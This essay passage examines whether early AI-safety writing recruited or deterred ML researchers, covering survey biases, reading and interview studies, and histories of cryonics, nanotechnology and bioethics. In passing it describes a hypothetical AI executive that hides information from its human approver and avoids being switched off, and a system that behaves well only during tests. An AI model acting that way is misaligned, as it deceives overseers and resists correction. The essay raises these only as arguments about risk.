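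The dates are a more serious problem. Rose thought most of the influence recorded in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, and the median respondent first came across the ideas in 2015. Because the advisers were looking for people they had noticed recently, they mostly passed over anyone who had read the Sequences in 2010 and started work soon afterwards. By 2016 a reader of *Superintelligence* could also read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and apply for a job at DeepMind. The survey is therefore least informative about the earlier years, when there was little else to read. "Bostrom's works" and "Yudkowsky's works" also included anything the two men wrote after 2014.

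Some respondents had been partly put off. Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 items as linked to the rationality community, and found that respondents disliked these items more often than the others and more often called them a hindrance. The pattern had exceptions, and some of the disliked items did well overall. Negative answers were rare, making up less than 10 per cent of the points for all but a few items. The least popular item, which only 17 per cent of those with an opinion viewed favourably, was not one of the 10 linked to the rationality community.

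Open Philanthropy did not name the low scorers, so the complaints may have been about workshops or organisations rather than essays. But the complaints came from people who had stayed. If some of them thought that parts of the rationality community had hindered them, others had probably left for the same reason.

### The people missing from surveys of recruits

Rose acknowledged this problem, describing the results as "primarily data about success stories". Someone who was completely repelled would not have had the kind of career that led an adviser to recommend them. This is survivorship bias, and a higher response rate would not have removed it. Smaller projects have the same weakness. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on conversations with eleven people in the field and notes that they are not a random sample.

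An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 ML researchers come across a text about superintelligence. It persuades 20 of them to join AI safety who would not have joined otherwise. Another 40 would have joined a plainer effort, but they stay away because the text convinces them that the subject is nonsense. The other 940 would not have joined in any case.

| Researchers in the invented example | With the text | With a plainer effort instead | With neither |
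|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Join | Stay away | Stay away |
| 40 | Stay away | Join | Stay away |
| 940 | Stay away | Stay away | Stay away |

A surveyor who later questions people in AI safety will meet the 20 and none of the 40. All 20 will say, truthfully, that the text recruited them, and the surveyor will conclude that it worked well. The calculation that matters is:

Net effect = researchers gained − researchers lost

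The difference here is 20 − 40 = −20, so the field has 20 fewer people than it would have had with the plainer effort. Compared with publishing nothing, the text added 20 people. Defenders and critics of the early writing can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about its effect, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

Surveys of recruits can also exaggerate the gains. Suppose 15 more researchers read the text before joining, but would have joined after either version. They will credit the text too, so the surveyor will count 35 successes, although the net effect is still −20.

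Researchers also differ in how useful they are. If each of the 20 did more than twice as much good work as each of the 40 would have done, the text would still have helped on balance. People who think the difficulty of the Sequences selected for independent minds are in effect making this claim. Open Philanthropy used career weights to try to allow for such differences among people who had joined, but nobody can assign a weight to people who never did.

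A researcher counts as lost only if they stayed away because of the early writing and would have been willing to join a field presented more plainly. This excludes researchers like Brooks, who disliked the writing but would not have joined in any case. A survey that measured only dislike would therefore overestimate the damage, just as a survey of gratitude overestimates the benefit.

Open Philanthropy came closest to studying the people missing from its survey when it asked respondents to imagine people "very, very similar to you" who had not yet engaged with these ideas, and to suggest how to attract them. Of the 217 respondents, 126 answered, and their suggestions varied so much that no single remedy stood out. The answers were guesses, because the respondents had engaged with the ideas and the people they were imagining had not.

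### Eight readings for ML researchers

People who were put off are more likely to be found among ML researchers outside AI safety. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed about 28 of these researchers eight introductions to AI safety. The participants came from a random selection of people who had papers at three leading ML conferences in 2021. Each participant read or watched all eight introductions and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

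Steinhardt, who had once advised MIRI to write differently for academics, came first with the opening posts of his 2022 blog series, "More Is Different for AI". A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the risks came next, followed by Sam Bowman's essay urging other researchers who work on language to take safety seriously. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment" and Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" were next, and then a talk by Christiano on current research. The bottom two were Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power.

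The participants' complaints resembled those Ng, Littman and Steinhardt had made years earlier. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They also asked for empirical evidence and something realistic rather than speculative.

Gates and Burns thought highly of the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and noted that effective altruists tended to like them too. All three pieces finished in the bottom half of the ranking. People who already accept an argument seem to be poor judges of which version will appeal to ML researchers. This may help explain why MIRI was slow to see what was wrong with its own presentation.

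The exact order is uncertain. When people rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the results calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time even if the two pieces were equally popular. That calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces. Comparing each person's two scores would have been a better test, though with 28 people it could still have missed a real difference.

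Russell's essay was the only text from 2008 to 2014 that Gates and Burns tested. They did not include the Sequences, *Superintelligence* or any other blog or popular book from those years, and a short piece by a famous AI scientist is hardly typical of the period's writing. The essay's ranking also depended on which texts it was compared with. It came fifth of eight in their survey, which included several recent pieces by ML researchers, but first in Field's later survey.

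### Style, status or content

The highest-rated pieces were mostly technical ones that ML researchers had written for one another, and the lowest-rated was by a philosopher. But the pieces differed in author and message as well as style, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these mattered, or whether ML researchers would accept the argument if it came in the right style.

The author's standing may have mattered a lot. Gates and Burns did not hide the authors' names from participants, some of whom said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. But a respected name was not enough. Russell, the most eminent author on the list, finished in the middle. Christiano finished four places below Gates, even though he was better known in ML and Gates was not an AI researcher. Gates's talk may have gained authority with ML researchers because it was about what their peers thought.

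Content is at least as plausible an explanation as tone. A reader pointed out that some of the popular pieces were less insistent about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about it. Steinhardt's posts spend little time on human extinction, which makes them easier to agree with. Carlsmith's low rating is hard to attribute to rudeness, since his talk was a careful philosophical case. If ML researchers dislike even a polite version of the argument that AI might seek power, a politer tone would have won over fewer of them in 2010 than critics of the early writing suppose. The main counter-example is Gates's talk, which dealt with the same dangers and came second in the ratings.

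The reading order may also have had an effect. Participants read Russell and Bowman first, then Steinhardt, then Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano, and then Gates and Schulman. Someone who found Carlsmith's argument far-fetched might have been in a worse mood when reading the next two pieces. Shuffling the order would have removed this problem, and showing some readers the same essay under a different author's name would have helped to separate the effect of the author's status from that of the writing style.

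Liking a piece also doesn't show that it changed someone's mind. A researcher can enjoy and agree with Steinhardt's posts yet continue the same project, or hate Carlsmith's talk and still be thinking about it a year later. Gates and Burns did not ask how far each piece had changed people's views of the risk. One reader suggested asking this, and worried that gentler introductions might attract people to topics with less bearing on human survival, as MIRI had feared in 2014.

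Another reader objected that framing was not the only issue. Many of the participants seemed to know the basic arguments and reject them, and this reader wanted to know why knowledgeable people had different priorities. The objection applies to the whole dispute over the early writing. If researchers understood Bostrom's argument and found it weak, a plainer version would probably not have persuaded them either.

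### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates had already tried talking to researchers instead of giving them something to read. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Nearly all of the researchers came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two large ML conferences. In each interview, Gates gave some reasons to worry about advanced AI, then discussed with the researcher what they thought and why.

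The arguments developed from those in the early writing. In one version, an AI acts as a company's chief executive and needs a person to approve its plans after reading a one-page memo. The AI has a reason to leave out anything that might make the person refuse and, like Omohundro's chess robot, a reason to avoid being switched off.

By Gates's count, 55 of the 91 researchers who responded to this argument called it valid, and 55 of 95 accepted that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Both counts are generous, because they include researchers who accepted the argument at some point in the conversation but also raised doubts. They still suggest that many ML researchers can take the central ideas of the early writing seriously when someone explains them in person. Thirty of those who accepted the argument about designers'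 intentions had never heard of AI alignment, so an earlier encounter with the subject can hardly have put them off it.

Five or six months later Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new at work. A lasting effect did not necessarily mean agreement, since researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were, if anything, more likely to report one than those who had accepted it.

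The numbers are weaker evidence of recruitment, because the follow-up email did not ask whether anybody had moved into AI safety, and "something new at work" could be as little as reading a paper. During the interviews, Gates discussed the possibility of working on alignment with 55 researchers, and 13 were potentially interested. None of those 13 later reported doing anything new. The 12 researchers who did had either said no or not answered the question about their interest. Interest expressed to a friendly interviewer may therefore be a poor guide to what someone will do.

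In Field's experiment, by comparison, short readings hardly changed anyone's opinion. Conversation has an advantage over reading because an interviewer can respond to objections. If someone thinks that ordinary testing will catch any problem, the interviewer can ask what happens if the system behaves well only during the test, whereas a reader with the same view can put the book down. Open Philanthropy's respondents also gave particular people about twice as much credit as written works on the measure that included both.

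But the comparison is not fair. Gates's interviews lasted most of an hour and Field's readings were short. Field measured opinions straight after reading, while Gates asked people months later to judge whether they had been affected, and they were replying to the person who had interviewed them. Gates's study had no group that read a text instead of being interviewed. The interviewees were paid, and they were probably more sociable than average, since Gates recalled that usually fewer than one in twenty of the conference authors answered the invitation.

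An important strength of Gates's invitation was that it asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so researchers who thought safety was for cranks had less reason to ignore it. If the early writing had turned most of its readers against the subject, those who had already heard of AI safety or alignment should have been harder to convince. Gates found a weak tendency for them to be easier to convince. This is some evidence against widespread damage, but by 2022 many of them would have heard of safety from colleagues or conference papers, and people who had decided in 2011 that it was nonsense may have been less willing to give up an hour.

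The interviews also help explain why sympathetic researchers seldom went on to work on alignment, and the reasons have little to do with tone. When Gates raised the idea of doing alignment research, researchers wanted to know which problems were close to their interests and skills. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer specific projects instead of general philosophical ideas, and should not expect people to abandon their research altogether. Researchers also rarely worried about AGI unless they believed it would arrive.

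### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys also miss the people who were put off. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed 123 former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 about their jobs, their funding and what the programme had done for them. Respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni. The survey is useful for judging the fellowship, but anyone who had dismissed AI safety after reading a blog would never have applied.

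Surveys of AI researchers in general have the opposite limitation. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3 per cent gave an answer about existential risk. People can put misinformation or misuse first and still think, like most of those in Field's survey, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the figure doesn't show that the early writing failed. Nor does it show how many researchers would have worked on safety if they had first heard about it in some other way.

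Surveying people before and after they hear a message comes closer to measuring its effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 per cent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power.

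We can learn little about ML researchers from that figure, because the audience had chosen to attend and didn't need to know anything about the field. The method is more useful, because surveying people before and after they hear the argument lets researchers count those who become less sympathetic as well as those who become more so. But it would still miss anyone who walked out in disgust, since they wouldn't have filled in the second questionnaire.

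### How to count the missing researchers

A randomised experiment could measure the net effect without identifying the individuals who were put off. The organisers would randomly assign ML doctoral students to three groups. One would read a text from the period, such as a chapter of *Superintelligence* or some of the Sequences, another would read the same argument in plain technical language, and the third would read something unrelated. Two or three years later, the organisers would count how many people in each group had worked on AI safety. They would have to include everyone who gave up after a page, because other surveys miss those people.

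With the numbers in the invented example, 20 in every 1,000 would join after reading the original text and 40 in every 1,000 after reading the plain version. The difference between the groups is the net effect of −20, although nobody could say which individuals the original text had put off. The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each of these two groups would need about

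7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 people,

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two requirements. That is about forty times as many as took part in Gates and Burns's pilot. A cheaper version could count smaller steps, such as signing up for a course, but interest of that kind may not last.

Such an experiment would also measure today's students, who have used capable AI systems and have probably heard about the danger already. To learn what happened between 2008 and 2014, researchers would need a list of names that did not depend on who later joined AI safety, such as everyone who started an ML doctorate at twenty universities in those years. They could ask these people first about their careers, and then about what they had read, what they had thought of it and whether they had ever considered working on safety. Old emails and forum accounts could confirm some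 of the answers. The study becomes harder every year, because someone who glanced at a blog post in 2011 and dismissed its author as a crank has probably forgotten it.

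## What happened in two fields that addressed the public first

Nobody can test how recruitment would have gone if the texts of 2008–2014 had been plainer, but advocates in other fields also went to the public early, and their results are known. Luke Muehlhauser studied several such fields in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), about two years after he stopped running MIRI. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and partly because good sources existed. Two of them, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had grown unusually slowly. He suspected that their advocates' behaviour was one reason, but he had looked at both quickly and warned that his impressions could easily be mistaken.

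According to Muehlhauser, advocates in both fields sought publicity before they had many technical results, which irritated established scientists in neighbouring fields. The advocates also disparaged those scientists, who responded by excluding them.

Sociologists call such exclusion "boundary work", meaning scientists' efforts to control what counts as science and who may speak for it. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) point out that earlier researchers mostly assumed these efforts succeed. Their history of American nanotechnology suggests that popular ideas can enter a science even when scientists exclude the people who thought of them.

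### Cryonics

Cryonicists store people at very low temperatures after death, hoping that future medicine will revive them. The neighbouring science is cryobiology, the study of how cold affects living things. In 1964, Robert Ettinger made the case for cryonics in a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. The freezing of a retired Californian psychology professor was front-page news in January 1967, as the historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin’*. By the time of Muehlhauser's study, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people.

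The main account of the quarrel, Darwin's *Cold War* (1991), comes from one side. Darwin describes himself as one of the "generals" and warns readers about his prejudices. The article draws partly on bylaws, letters and minutes, and partly on private conversations and anonymous informants. Muehlhauser took most of his examples of exclusion from it, and he also noted its likely bias.

Some cryobiologists cooperated with cryonicists at first. In July 1968 a New York cryonics society, which had to freeze its first patient with no advance warning, telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave practical advice. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, and often compared reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted the society's money for research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter.

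By early 1970, colleagues had pressed Karow and the other cryobiologists on a cryonics advisory board to resign. Karow told Darwin that he believed his links with cryonics had kept him off the editorial board of the field's journal, and that he had "learned his lesson".

In September 1982 members of the Society for Cryobiology voted overwhelmingly for new bylaws that let two-thirds of its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing dead people "in anticipation of their reanimation". Three years later the board refused to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists, although the work was about cooling dogs, not reviving the dead. A director then told the society's lawyer why it was worried. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, its practitioners charged clients for it, and any association with them would harm cryobiologists' careers.

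The society removed the rule in December 2017. In a 2018 statement, it said it respected people's freedom to choose cryonics but called the practice "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

Publicity and exclusion explain this history better than disparagement does. According to Darwin, cryonicists' criticism was mild and never personal until the mid-1970s, and they became aggressive only in the 1980s. Darwin is a partisan and may remember his own side as more polite than it was, and by 1991 he was himself calling cryobiology drab and overspecialised. But if his dates are right, the insults were more a result of the exclusion than a cause of it.

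He gives other reasons for the scientists' anger. Members of the public mistook cryobiologists for cryonicists and contacted them to ask about cryonics. One leading researcher complained that the media ignored his serious work in favour of "cadaver freezers". Cryonicists would have caused these problems even if they had been more courteous.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, proposed building "assemblers", tiny machines that could place atoms precisely and make almost anything, including more assemblers. He described the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected great wealth and much longer lives, but warned that runaway assemblers might consume the Earth and leave only "gray goo", an ending much like that of the paperclip story.

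Drexler published a paper on molecular engineering in a leading scientific journal in 1981, before he wrote for the public. But his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out only in 1992, six years after the popular one. McCray finds the early writings enthusiastic but short of scientific detail. He thinks the publicity made Drexler controversial, especially because Drexler did no traditional laboratory research.

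Drexler's idea both attracted and annoyed some chemists. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, acknowledged that the idea had first drawn him to the field. He spoke at conferences held by Drexler's Foresight Institute in 1995 and 1997 but rejected the concept of self-replicating machines.

Scientists kept the word "nanotechnology" but redefined it by size, to cover work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This included much existing physics and chemistry. They also kept some of the grand promises. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers hoping for a major funding programme had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler".

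They got the programme in January 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Its planners "largely ignored" Drexler's contributions, according to McCray. In December 2003 President Bush signed a law that allocated $3.7 billion to research at this scale, with nothing set aside for molecular manufacturing. (Muehlhauser dates the initiative itself to 2003, apparently confusing it with this law.)

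That same week *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a debate in which Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible and accused Drexler of having "scared our children". *The New Atlantis* wrote that the two men were talking past each other and had settled nothing. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, see boundary work on both sides and argue that science journalists presented a complicated set of uncertainties as a dispute between two camps, which attracted readers. The reporters who asked Ng about Musk's warnings had a similar incentive.

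Public funding for nanotechnology as scientists redefined it rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union, while Drexler's version of the field stayed small. Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, argues that speculative claims helped make the field legitimate, and Granqvist and Laurila find that popular futurism made the public and the government receptive to it. On this reading, Drexler's book helped bring scientists and money to nanotechnology, but very little of either to the problem he cared about.

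MIRI had feared a similar result from a plainer appeal to ML researchers. At their 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky had also told Karnofsky that nanotechnology's advocates had tried to engage academics and failed. They had indeed tried. The Foresight Institute invited eminent scientists to its conferences and gave prizes for research, and Drexler taught a course at Stanford. Muehlhauser, who was at that meeting, later drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history, that advocates should not have annoyed the academics in the first place.

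### How well AI safety fits

The early writers on superintelligence also addressed the public before they had many technical results, but their widest publicity came late. Eighteen years passed between Ettinger's book and the cryobiologists' bylaw, and fourteen between *Engines of Creation* and the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Only a few months separated *Superintelligence* from the open letter of January 2015, so resentment had much less time to build. ML researchers also had less reason for envy, because after 2012 their own results were attracting headlines and large sums from technology companies.

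Muehlhauser found that some chemists and cryobiologists wrongly believed that media attention had brought their rivals substantial funding. Ng's complaint in 2016 about resources wasted on a phantom closely resembles that belief, since AI safety was still receiving little money.

Disparagement fits Yudkowsky's early pages on AI but not the work of Bostrom or Omohundro. Exclusion hardly fits. The AAAI panel of 2009 mildly distanced the field from the idea of an intelligence explosion by doubting it publicly, but both of the panel's chairs later helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. AAAI's president accepted one of Musk's grants, whereas Karow's colleagues had reproached him for taking cryonicists' money. No AI society is known to have adopted anything like the bylaw of 1982.

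Less public forms of exclusion would be harder to find. Karow apparently reached his conclusion in private, and it is on record because he mentioned it to a cryonicist who wrote it down.

### Other explanations for the slow growth

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have grown slowly simply because their central claims were doubtful, which is the best reason to distrust the lesson and one that Muehlhauser himself raised. If nobody can revive a frozen person or build an assembler, scientists had good reason to stay away, and the advocates would have gained few recruits by behaving better. Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether the behaviour he described had made much difference.

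Many ML researchers also thought that the machines in question were impossible or very distant, but AI differs from both fields because ML research itself kept producing evidence against that view after 2012. Cryobiology produced no comparable evidence for cryonics, and in 2018 the Society for Cryobiology could still state that nobody knew how to revive a whole mammal after freezing it. The dispute about assemblers was harder to settle because, according to *The Drexler-Smalley Debate*, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about the goals and methods of nanotechnology as well as the facts.

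Money is another possible explanation. Some veteran cryonicists told Darwin that cryobiologists would have supported them, or at least kept quiet, if cryonics could have paid for mainstream research. In 1974 one cryobiologist offered to test how well existing freezing methods worked, but the cryonicists could not afford the study. AI safety had Musk's grants, so an academic who was unsure about superintelligence could still gain from working on safety.

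AI safety did grow. MIRI had few researchers in 2014, while by 2025 a single fellowship programme had more than a hundred former fellows. This should not have happened if early publicity and scorn reliably stunt a field. Someone who accepts Muehlhauser's pattern can reply that AI safety escaped it because its advocates turned to academics in 2015 and 2016. But this reply makes the pattern almost impossible to refute, because slow growth would confirm it and fast growth could be attributed to a timely change of course.

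A better test is a field whose advocates changed their approach without the technology advancing to help them. Molecular nanotechnology comes close. Drexler wrote a technical book, and the Foresight Institute courted scientists and by 2005 was playing down self-replicating machines. The field stayed marginal. Drexler may have acted too late to repair his reputation, but his experience suggests that a more academic approach is not enough by itself. AI safety's growth therefore probably owed much to progress in AI, which came in the same years as its change of approach.

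Two cases are also very few to draw a pattern from. Advocates in other fields may have courted the public and insulted the experts without suffering for it, and anyone looking for "failure modes" would overlook those fields.

### Bioethics as a counterexample

Muehlhauser's most thorough case was bioethics, a field that outsiders built while many doctors objected. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised moral questions that the American medical profession mostly neglected. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers took them up. When a senator asked the surgeon Owen Wangensteen whether such people could offer useful insights, he replied that he could not see how, and that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best."

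The outsiders still got their subject into medical schools. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. The share of schools requiring one had reached 84 per cent by 1984, and bioethicists had written the available textbook. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders achieved much of this with $10 million to $20 million and some luck. A new field can therefore succeed even if established experts resent it.

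However, bioethicists could do the work themselves without recruiting doctors, and American courts, government commissions and medical schools then gave them authority over what doctors did. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that they succeeded because organised medicine in America had given up its authority over ethics. In Europe, where medical societies had kept that authority, bioethicists had much less influence. The early bioethicists also relied heavily on institutes, workshops and a journal, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of starting with popular books.

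Muehlhauser's study does include a popular book that recruited people. When a colleague asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal welfare movement what had first drawn them in, more than half named Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). All of them had stayed in the movement, so the figure has the same bias as surveys of AI safety researchers. Campaigners could also start work without help from the farmers they criticised, whereas safety research on real neural networks needed ML researchers to do or supervise it.
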